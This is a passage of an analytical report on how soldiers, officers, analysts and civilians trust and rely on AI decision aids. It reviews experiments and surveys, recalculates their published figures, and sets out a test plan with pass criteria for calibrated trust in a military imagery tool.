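In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 cadets in a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

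Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. There were nine conditions. Eight came from combining three features of the advice:

- its source, described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- its testing, described as extensive or still under way
- its correctness, right or wrong

In the ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to change their answer.

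The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues give switching rates of 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public in their summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the text. They do not explain the difference, though the ratio is similar in both.

The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The young members of the public barely responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, and it was reasonable given what the cadets had read. But the "extensively tested" source was wrong just as often as the other one, so the result does not show that cadets could recognise wrong advice.

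Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets changed their answers to follow wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), a statistically significant difference. The paper defines "algorithm aversion" as not following right advice, and reports it in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

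### What the percentages are based on

The totals behind these figures must include all AI advice in the easy rounds, both right and wrong, although Kahn and colleagues describe the figures as coming from trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets make 1,180 trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have had AI advice, close to the reported total of 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592.

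The following recalculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that half of the advice was wrong, as the design implies. It also assumes that participants' first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets were right 77% of the time and members of the public 52%.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice (published) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to wrong advice (published) | 20 | 143 |
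| Share of all these trials (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| Switches as a share of wrong advice (estimate) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | 199 | 414 |
| Right answers given up (estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The rates for wrong advice alone are about twice the published ones. They match the paper's regression, which used only wrong-advice trials and predicted automation bias in 8.3% of them for cadets and 18.2% for the public. After the correction, cadets still followed wrong advice less often than the public did. About 8% is a better estimate of how often a cadet follows wrong AI advice than the published 3.9%.

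The last row of the table is closest to the score that Schemmer and colleagues propose. It suggests that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets kept about 90% of their right answers and the public kept about 65%. These figures are less certain because accuracy under time pressure may have differed from accuracy in practice.

The aversion figures have a more serious problem, because they almost certainly include cases in which a cadet had the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion among the cadets, but they received right advice in only about 258 easy trials. If cadets had rejected advice that contradicted their first answer in all 229 cases, their first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 trials, although they had been wrong only 23% of the time in practice.

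If the cadets kept their practice accuracy, they would have agreed with right advice from the start in about 199 trials. That leaves 59 disagreements, of which about 30, or roughly half, were real refusals. The same estimate for the public is about 304 out of 382, or 80%. So the cadets may have been clearly less averse to right advice than the public, although the paper reports no difference. This estimate is rough. If the cadets' accuracy had been 70%, their refusal rate would be 62%. Only a count of trials by first answer, advice and final answer could show whether the groups differed. Until someone publishes that count, the paper's conclusion that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice is unsupported.

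### Other limits of the comparison

The two groups differed in more than military education. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying the aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but less clearly so of the decision to follow an AI. The cadets were also mostly men (72%, against 43% of the public), and more of them studied science or engineering. They attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

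The difference in skill may matter most. With two possible labels, the public's 52% in practice is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested source, so part of what the paper counts as automation bias may have been a reasonable decision to follow advice that happened to be wrong.

The cadets' advantage remains after the regression controls for practice accuracy, but a score based on five aircraft is a poor measure of skill. If all members of the public had been equally skilled, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Most of the variation in practice scores was therefore noise, so controlling for these scores can remove only a little of the effect of skill.

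The advice also had no value on average, because it was right only half of the time. In such a test, skilled people do better the less they switch. The cadets' caution might make them less accurate with an aid that was right 90% of the time, but this experiment can't show whether they would be less cautious with better advice.

Participants in the ninth condition could not revise their answers, so the experiment did not measure how often people change their minds after a second look without advice. A unit that repeats the test should measure this.

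Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not detect errors of omission either. Participants had to answer before they received advice, so they could not overlook something because the AI had not flagged it. A test for omissions would use images with launchers that the tool misses. The evaluator would show them to some analysts with the tool running and to others without it, then compare how many launchers each group finds. If the analysts with the tool find fewer, the difference measures omission.

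### Stated trust and behaviour at West Point

After the ten aircraft, participants rated seven statements about AI, which Kahn and colleagues combined into a trust score from 0 to 1. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. Kahn and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test counts each person ten times, once for every aircraft. If each person were counted once, the difference would probably not be significant. An evaluator with only the trust scores would have expected the two groups to treat AI advice similarly.

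The averages combine differences that partly cancel out. Far fewer cadets than members of the public found AI "sinister", which raised the cadets' score. But cadets were less likely to think that AI is generally more accurate than humans. Cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed were ahead by 27 points. This is the only one of the seven statements directly relevant to whether to follow an AI's identification, and the answers to it fit the cadets' behaviour. The others concern excitement, danger, unethical organisations, benefits and interest in everyday use.

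Trust scores did not predict individual behaviour either. In the regression on wrong advice, a person's beliefs about AI had no significant effect on whether they followed the advice. The nine-country results are less clear. Horowitz and Kahn report that people with more trust in AI switched more after AI advice, especially when the AI was described as extensively tested. But in their regressions, which also account for background in AI, the coefficient for positive sentiment was negative in all four models and significant at the 5% level in one.

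One explanation is that the questions were about AI in general, while the behaviour concerned one unfamiliar algorithm. But even when a questionnaire asks about the particular system, trust ratings can barely change when behaviour does. In the hotel-review experiment, trust in the AI advisor averaged 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although participants with explanations corrected nearly a third more of their errors.

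### Army aviators and automated tasks

Stronger evidence would come from military users who work with a system for a while and rate that same system. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, ran such a study at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, handling radio communications, tracking a target and managing resources.

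Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. Automation could take over any of the tasks, and it was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators could turn on the automation without a prompt, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or after a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which the paper calls compliance. Ranes and colleagues use "reliance" more narrowly than usual, to mean the share of time the automation was on.

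Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire about their general propensity to trust automation. After each trial, they completed the 12-item questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, which Ranes and colleagues call the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. Aviators with a higher propensity reported more trust in this automation (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire predicted how long the automation stayed on, how often aviators themselves turned it on or how often they accepted a prompt.

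The type of task was a much better predictor of whether an aviator would use the automation than his trust in it. Each task came up 68 times, once per aviator and trial. The aviators themselves turned on the automation 59 times for resource management and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

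Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict use. Their results support this conclusion for this task but don't show that trust and use are unrelated. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it about four times out of five.

The aviators used the automation about equally often at both levels of reliability. If their trust had been calibrated, we would expect them to have used the more reliable version more. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. This is plausible because scores rose by about one point for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on. With four tasks to do at once, help that works 70% of the time may well be better than none. Five minutes may also have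 been too short for the aviators to notice the difference in reliability.

This test measured whether aviators handed over tasks rather than whether they took advice. The aviators did not first give answers of their own, so nobody can calculate how many of their errors they corrected or how many right decisions they gave up. Trust and use might be more closely linked with a targeting aid that asks an officer to accept or reject each suggestion, because the officer has to consider each one.

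### Accurate and inaccurate advice in a fighter cockpit

In a study with a larger difference in accuracy, people did adjust. For *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each participant used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four simulated uncrewed combat aircraft against enemy air defences. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, the simulation company that paid for the study.

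Each mission had five radar contacts, some real and some decoys. The system combined the uncrewed aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score against the readings of the individual aircraft. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

According to the text, the advice was right throughout one mission and wrong throughout another. In a third it was right for the first three contacts and wrong for the last two, and in the fourth it was wrong for the first three and right for the last two. (The paper's design table gives different patterns for two of the missions, but the results fit the text.)

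During the missions, participants rated their trust on the tablet from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the advice was good or started out good, and 2.37 in the other two. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more contacts correctly in the two missions with higher trust. Unlike the aviators, they received advice that was consistently wrong at times, and they learned the correct answer after every decision. An imagery analyst who rarely learns what the objects she flagged turned out to be has much less evidence for judging an AI's advice.

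Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy sets the level of trust for the rest of a mission, because trust did not change significantly when the advice became better or worse halfway through. But the total number of right recommendations could also explain the difference in trust, since the mission that began well had three and the one that began badly had only two. Comparing two missions with the same number of right recommendations in a different order would separate the effect of order from the effect of the total.

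The link between trust and behaviour depended on how the researchers measured trust. A questionnaire after each mission, adapted from the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, correlated with how often participants followed the recommendations (0.48) and how accurately they identified contacts (0.41). The tablet ratings did not correlate significantly with either, although Scielzo and Lin later write that both measures were related to performance. The researchers gave more weight to tablet ratings made soon after a report, so these ratings may partly reflect participants' reactions to the latest success or failure.

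The two significant correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. They combine missions with good and bad advice. Good advice made people trust the system more, follow it more and identify more contacts correctly. This would produce a correlation even if trusting participants followed the advice no more often than sceptical ones within any one mission. The calculation also treats several missions by the same person as if they came from different people. To find out whether trust predicts behaviour, an evaluator has to compare people who received equally accurate advice.

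Some researchers hope to measure trust through physical signals instead of questionnaires. Scielzo and Lin gave participants a wristband, but lost much of the data because the metal shell of the cockpit interfered with the connection. The pilots' heart rates differed slightly between the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each report, but the difference was tiny compared with the normal variation and could just as well have come from surprise or excitement as from a change in trust. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) warn in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* that physiological measures can be costly and intrusive, and mix trust with other states when used alone. They add that behaviour is not a direct measure of trust either, because it depends on the task.

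## Testing trust with officers and soldiers before a system is fielded

Most experiments on reliance have used novices, so their results are weak evidence of how a trained analyst or a platoon in the field will treat a decision aid. An armed force can gather evidence from its own people in three ways before it fields a system. Survey experiments show which features make officers more willing to trust a system they have only read about. Exercises show how soldiers' trust changes as they train with the equipment and see it fail. Checklists let users rate how well a system explains and supports its output.

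### How a conjoint survey works

A programme office can use a conjoint survey to find out whether officers care more about an aid's accuracy or about keeping a person in control. If it asked them directly, they would probably say that both matter a great deal. In the survey, officers rate complete descriptions of systems, and a computer picks each feature at random. One description might combine high accuracy, full autonomy and no regulation, and the next moderate accuracy, shared control and national regulation.

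Because the features in each description are chosen at random, descriptions with high accuracy have, on average, the same mix of other features as those with moderate accuracy. If officers give the first group an average rating of 3.8 and the second 3.4, high accuracy raises the average rating by 0.4 points compared with moderate accuracy. Researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect. They can calculate it for every feature from the same set of ratings, so one experiment can test nine features. The average rating of all descriptions that share a feature, such as the 3.8 here, is called a marginal mean.

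The published effect of a feature is an average over all the other features, so it can hide large differences between systems. If accuracy mattered to officers only in strike systems, and a quarter of the descriptions involved strikes, the published effect would be a quarter of the effect in strike systems. Researchers can estimate effects for particular combinations of features, but each combination appears in fewer ratings, so those estimates are less certain.

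### What war-college officers trusted

Lushenko ran a conjoint survey in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he reports nearly 100 good responses and more than 800 ratings. The convenience sample does not represent the US military as a whole, but the future generals and admirals at these colleges will help decide which systems the armed forces adopt.

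Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. The officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. These were the main effects:

| Feature | Comparison | Effect on trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
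| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Human control | Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |

An effect of 0.11 equals 0.44 points on the original five-point scale, and −0.31 equals about 1.2 points. Because the officers gave ratings, these effects are more accurately described as changes in the average strength of trust, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust.

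Civilian harm had by far the largest effect. Even so, systems with the highest number of civilian deaths were rated 0.47 on average, just below the neutral midpoint of 0.5. In their comments, some officers weighed these deaths against the soldiers a system saved. One was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

The officers trusted systems with shared control more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Trust averaged 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. They objected to full autonomy most strongly when the system carried out strikes. One officer wanted any strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable.

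The officers clearly wanted some regulation, but there is little evidence that they preferred international oversight, which Lushenko stresses, to national oversight. Systems under international regulation averaged 0.67 and those under US regulation 0.66, and the difference was not significant.

He found no clear effect of the platform (ground, air or space) or of which other country had adopted the technology. The result for countries is weaker because the survey named six, so each appeared in only about 135 ratings, too few to rule out a small effect.

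The officers' answers were fairly consistent. When they saw the same description before and after the nine tasks, their ratings agreed 87% of the time. But other groups may weigh the features differently. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to almost 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission.

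### Why hypothetical answers may not match use

The officers in the conjoint survey rated their trust after reading how many civilians had died and how much the system had helped the mission. An officer deciding whether to accept a proposed target can only guess at these outcomes. The large effect of civilian deaths on trust may therefore partly reflect disapproval of the result.

The descriptions also gave each system's precision, which users normally have to learn from experience. This matters because the Army aviators used automation about equally often whether it was more or less reliable. A senior officer may prefer a more precise system and still not notice when precision drops.

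Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis and that it recorded attitudes only once. The study is about AI for strategic decisions, but its scenario describes an Army technology in combat. Lushenko argues that the attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that researchers who doubt this test scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

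Asking soldiers for exact thresholds does not solve the problem. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 mostly American soldiers about autonomous weapons. Twenty-two of them said how confident an AI would have to be in its own output before they would act on it, and the averages were between 70% and 80%. In a separate questionnaire with free-text answers, soldiers wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly forces and civilians.

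Confidence and accuracy are different quantities, so these answers do not necessarily contradict each other. But if an AI's confidence figures were well calibrated, a soldier who acted on a figure of 75% would be wrong one time in four. A 75% threshold makes sense for a strike only if a wrongful strike is no more than three times as bad as a missed target. The soldiers probably did not mean this. The questions covered several steps between finding a target and attacking it, so for some soldiers "action" may have meant something less drastic than firing.

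The survey is more useful for showing what information soldiers want. They asked how a system distinguishes friend from foe, how often it had succeeded and failed in similar missions, and at what ranges it is safe and effective. Decision-makers wanted to try the system themselves under many adverse conditions. If they couldn't, they most valued reports from soldiers who had, and they also wanted test results from disinterested third parties. A programme office could supply most of this information before asking anyone to rate their trust in the system.

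Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude from their own difficulties that questions should be simpler and cover specific functions of a specific system. Soldiers should answer them after using the system or at least seeing a demonstration.

### Soldiers at six events

Mezzacappa's group, the US Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, also collected data from soldiers who had handled the equipment. The data were for the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the US defense department and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched in 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon's 2024 announcement, *SEI and DoD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI.

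Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two missions with no robots, a few robots or many | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled equipment and watched four drone systems | After each demonstration |
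| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | Afterwards |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them against an opposing force | 11 of them before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning systems | Before and after training, and after the exercise |
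| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or fired a robot's gun | Before and after training, and after use |

Most of this equipment was weapons, and the AI mission-planning systems at the engineering event came closest to a decision aid for a military staff. Evaluators can therefore learn more from the programme's methods than from the equipment it tested.

The four rounds of questions in the force-on-force exercise can separate the effect of training on trust from the effect of using the system. If a platoon's trust rises during training and drops after the first mission, the training probably led soldiers to expect too much of the system.

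But the 11 soldiers belonged to the same platoon. If their drone crashes in front of all of them, all 11 trust scores may fall for the same reason, and the evaluator learns only how one platoon reacted to one crash. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether trust fell because of the drone or because of rain, exhaustion or a sceptical sergeant.

The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. The researchers assigned the 18 soldiers who flew the drone to three groups, and the drone's level of success differed between them. Calibrated trust should be higher in the groups where the drone did better. However, the event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers who trained with it could finish a round of practice.

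Breakdowns like these are realistic, but an evaluator can't schedule them, so the researchers built difficulties and errors from the table-top and force-on-force exercises into the virtual environment. There, an evaluator can show every participant the same failure at the same moment and record whether each one keeps using the system.

For a month around the force-on-force exercises, researchers also stayed with the soldiers and recorded them with body cameras and microphones. Researchers can use such recordings to explain a change in a trust score. For example, a recording might show that an operator stopped launching a drone because of its battery rather than its AI. In the laboratory's surveys, soldiers judged weapons as a whole, including weight, battery life and ruggedness, so a low score does not necessarily reflect their view of the algorithm.

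### The soldier questionnaire and its problems

The laboratory wanted questions about combat, which general trust questionnaires don't cover, so it developed them with a major and a sergeant first class at West Point. In many questions, soldiers chose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. The form combined ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false questions and short written answers.

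Asking soldiers to compare the AI with a comrade is useful for a leader who has to decide whether to send a robot or a soldier. But it is an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because the answer also depends on the comrade. A soldier with an excellent partner may prefer that partner to a very reliable robot.

A factor analysis of answers from three of the events found four groups of questions. Three concerned how well the device worked and followed the mission plan, how negligent or dangerous it was, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because its questions were positive statements about trust but negatively related to the factor. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or combined two statements in one. The three events involved only 67 soldiers, which is few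 for a factor analysis, so the groups may not be stable.

The laboratory has published this overview and the preliminary survey results, but no trust scores from the six events, and it was still analysing the data in 2025. Another CaTE publication, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), advises developers on how to prepare data for trustworthy systems. It does not cover soldiers' trust, which the laboratory studies. Nobody has yet shown from the CaTE data whether soldiers' trust in a system matched its trustworthiness.

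### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

Testing with a checklist can begin before there is equipment to take to the field. In 2019, a team from government and industry developed one such checklist, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), by adapting the standards US intelligence agencies use to judge their analysts' reports. Raters give a system 1 to 4 points on each of nine criteria, for a total of 9 to 36.

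Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two decision aids to test it. The examples in this table come from the fuller version of Facewise, an aid that compares a traveller's identity photo with a live picture:

| Criterion | What raters judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the system identifies its sources and methods | Names the image collections behind its training |
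| Uncertainty | Whether it shows and explains uncertainty | Confidence from 0% to 100% |
| Distinguishing | Whether it separates results from underlying data | Warns of an expired document or altered photo |
| Analysis of alternatives | Whether it presents other plausible results | Probabilities of both a match and a mismatch |
| Customer relevance | Whether the information helps the user | Alerts about people who may need more screening |
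| Logic | Whether users can see how it reached a result | Explains how it classifies photos |
| Change | Whether it shows how results compare with earlier ones | Reports how often officer and system have agreed |
| Accuracy | Whether it judges as accurately as its information allows | Shows its performance on training data |
| Visualization | Whether images make the result clearer | Highlights the facial features that mattered most |

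The basic version of Facewise left out most of these features. Each of 146 US airport security officers used one version to judge pairs of photos. The other aid, READIT, groups and summarises documents. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used it to search news about a fictional city for a terrorist threat. They then wrote a report, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5.

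| Average result | Facewise, basic | Facewise, fuller | READIT, basic | READIT, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 21.0 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| Trust, 12-item scale (1 to 7) | 4.18 | 4.62 | 4.42 | 5.11 |
| Performance | 75% correct | 77% correct | 3.33 of 5 | 2.82 of 5 |

Both fuller versions had significantly higher MAST totals. Trust was significantly higher for the fuller Facewise, but the difference for READIT could have been due to chance with so few analysts. A second trust questionnaire showed no significant overall difference for either aid. The fuller versions did not significantly improve performance either. Security officers with the fuller Facewise took about two seconds longer per pair, and analysts with the fuller READIT wrote slightly worse reports, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

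People who rated an aid higher on MAST also tended to trust it more. The MAST total accounted for 31% of the variation in trust among the security officers and 58% among the analysts. As with the BumpOut ratings, a general impression of the aid may explain part of this link.

Another reason to expect higher MAST ratings for the fuller versions is that participants read a description of the relevant features next to each question. Those with the basic Facewise read, for example, that it did not indicate its confidence in a decision, so they were unlikely to give it the top rating for uncertainty.

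A high MAST total does not prove that a system is trustworthy. Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, yet officers rated the fuller one higher for accuracy (2.82 against 2.42) because the display had changed their impression. An evaluator who uses MAST should replace the accuracy rating with a measured error rate.

Salehi and colleagues point out that it would be possible to check whether trust in Facewise matched its performance, though they did not do so. Its algorithm was right about 95% of the time on ordinary test images and about 56% on difficult ones. If half of the experiment's image pairs were ordinary and half were difficult, the algorithm alone would have scored roughly 75%, about the same as the officers who used it. Asking the officers to rate their trust separately for clear and difficult photos would have shown whether they knew the algorithm was less accurate on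 the difficult ones.

MAST can still be useful early in development. If a low score for uncertainty leads developers to add confidence figures, users can at least check those figures against results. Developers would need to test the system with users to learn whether the figures improve their decisions.

### A test plan

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, advise military testers to aim for calibrated trust rather than the highest possible trust. They observe that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, so someone other than the vendor should run the test and set the pass marks. The following plan uses the earlier example of an imagery tool that sorts vehicles into launchers and trucks. For illustration, the tool is right 90% of the time in the desert and 50% in towns, and analysts alone are right 70% of the time in both.

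The evaluator recruits 24 analysts, both junior and experienced, from the units that will receive the tool. They should not all be volunteers, who may like AI more than their colleagues do. Everyone gets the training the units plan to give, because the test should also reveal faults in it. Commanders who will receive the results can take part in a separate test.

To get a baseline without AI, the evaluator prepares two equally difficult sets of 80 images, each with 40 from the desert and 40 from towns. Half of the analysts label the first set with the tool and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse. Within each group, half use the tool first. The evaluator can then compare each analyst's work with and without the tool, and see how analysts label each image without advice.

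A test's time limit should match real work. CISS's *New paper on the use of AI in military intelligence* (2025), from the German armed forces' university in Munich, summarises an experiment that compared analysis with and without AI. The group with AI did significantly better under time pressure, but only under certain conditions. A test without a deadline could easily give a different result.

The evaluator seeds each set with wrong labels at the tool's known error rates, on 4 of the 40 desert images and 20 of the 40 town images, and adds a few images in which the tool misses a launcher altogether. For every wrong label, the evaluator compares analysts who saw it with analysts who judged the same image unaided. If 70% of the unaided group are right but only 55% of those with the tool are, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points.

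The errors in the test should resemble those the unit will meet. According to Razin and Alexander, the Patriot tests before the 2003 war included hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories and some live flights, but many coalition flights during the war had features that the tests did not include. The evaluator of the imagery tool should therefore collect difficult images from recent exercises and operations as well as from the developer.

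In a final block of 20 desert images, the tool's accuracy drops to 60%, as it might if an enemy introduced a new decoy. Analysts should receive only the feedback they would get in service. If they fail to notice the drop, they may need better feedback from operations. The evaluator warns everyone at the start that performance may change and explains all the planted errors at the end.

Analysts complete a short trust questionnaire before and after training, and again after each block of images. Each time, they also estimate what percentage of the tool's labels are right in the desert and in towns. A longer questionnaire at the end can help explain the scores. Razin and Alexander recommend combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour.

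**Pass criterion.** The evaluator writes down the pass marks before the test. They might look like this:

| Measure | Desert | Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the tool's accuracy, including its margin of error | Between 80% and 100% | Between 40% and 60% |
| Analysts whose estimate is off by more than 20 points | No more than 3 of 24 | No more than 3 of 24 |
| Analysts' accuracy with the tool | About 90% or more, like the tool alone | About 70% or more, like analysts alone |
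| Change in the estimate after the tool's accuracy drops to 60% | Falls by at least 15 points | Not tested |

The limit on individual errors is necessary because the average estimate can match the tool's accuracy even when nobody is calibrated. Suppose the tool is right in 50% of town images. If 12 analysts think it is right in 25% of them and the other 12 think 75%, their average is also 50%. The first group would ignore the tool too readily, and the second would follow it too often.

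The margin of error matters because averages from small tests are uncertain. If the analysts' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin for 24 people is about 6 points. An average of 53% for towns would pass, since the range from 47% to 59% fits within the limits, but an average of 56% would not. With six analysts, the margin would be about 16 points and no average could pass. By contrast, a rule that required only "no significant difference" from the tool's real accuracy would be easiest to pass with the fewest analysts.

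None of the pass marks requires a high trust score. Analysts can rate their trust in the tool at 2 out of 7 for towns and still pass, because a tool that is right half the time between two equally common labels is no better than guessing. They fail if they rate it 6 out of 7 and estimate 85% accuracy in both settings. If the unit passes for the desert but fails for towns, the commander can field the tool for desert images only.

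A pass applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. Razin and Alexander call for repeated testing after fielding, because an AI system can become less accurate as conditions change, even if it isn't updated. Each retest needs new images, because analysts may otherwise remember the tool's mistakes from the last test.

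## Correcting trust that is too high or too low

A test may show that analysts follow an imagery tool too readily in towns and not readily enough in the desert. Telling them to trust the tool less would then improve their work in towns but worsen it in the desert. A unit therefore needs to know where analysts trust the tool too much or too little before it chooses a remedy.

### Diagnosing the problem

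The evaluator looks at the analyst's estimate of the tool's accuracy and at the images on which her first answer differs from the tool's label. In this example, the tool is again right on 90% of desert images and 50% of town images, and the analyst is right on 70% of each.

| Problem | What she does when she and the tool disagree | Her estimate of its accuracy | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
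| Over-reliance | Usually switches in towns, where the tool is right in only 30% of disagreements | Too high | Show her its errors, or slow down acceptance |
| Under-reliance | Usually keeps her answer in the desert, where the tool is right in 79% of disagreements | Too low | Show her its record and its reasons |
| Cannot tell good advice from bad | Switches equally often after right and wrong advice | Possibly accurate | Give her information about each case |

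Her estimate helps separate mistaken trust from other causes. If she knows the tool is right only half the time in towns but forwards its flags anyway, the cause is probably the queue or her orders, which a better display will not fix.

Readers can easily mistake the third problem for the first. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 civilians about meals for people with diabetes, before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 right answers they had started with (46%). When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 errors (42%). Chen and colleagues call this over-reliance, but participants switched about equally often in both situations. If they had been more suspicious of all the AI's suggestions, they would have missed many of the 200 corrections.

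*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sorts remedies into information about the AI, procedures that make users think harder, and training. Almost all the experiments on these remedies used civilians, so a unit should try a remedy on its own people before adopting it.

### Displayed confidence

When an AI tool shows a confidence figure with each suggestion, an operator can use it to decide which suggestions to check. For example, she can accept an image label shown with 95% confidence but open the original image when the figure is 55%. This only works if labels shown with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

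Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They asked 126 civilians recruited online to decide whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but the average confidence it displayed differed between groups.

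| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | No mismatch |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

A 10-point error in the average confidence figure thus removed about two fifths of the AI's benefit. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

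In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 civilians whether the AI's stated confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback after each of ten practice photos. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the fault. They adopted 46% of its advice instead of 70%, but their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the earlier 7.2. Their average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as accurate as before. They had learned that its confidence figures were too high and concluded that its predictions were worse too.

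The paper reports that "misuse" fell from 41% to 32% and "disuse" rose from 73% to 80%. "Misuse" is probably the share of adopted advice that was wrong, and "disuse" the share of rejected advice that was right. They cannot be the share of wrong advice that was adopted and the share of right advice that was rejected, because participants would then have adopted between 20% and 32% of the advice, and they adopted 46%.

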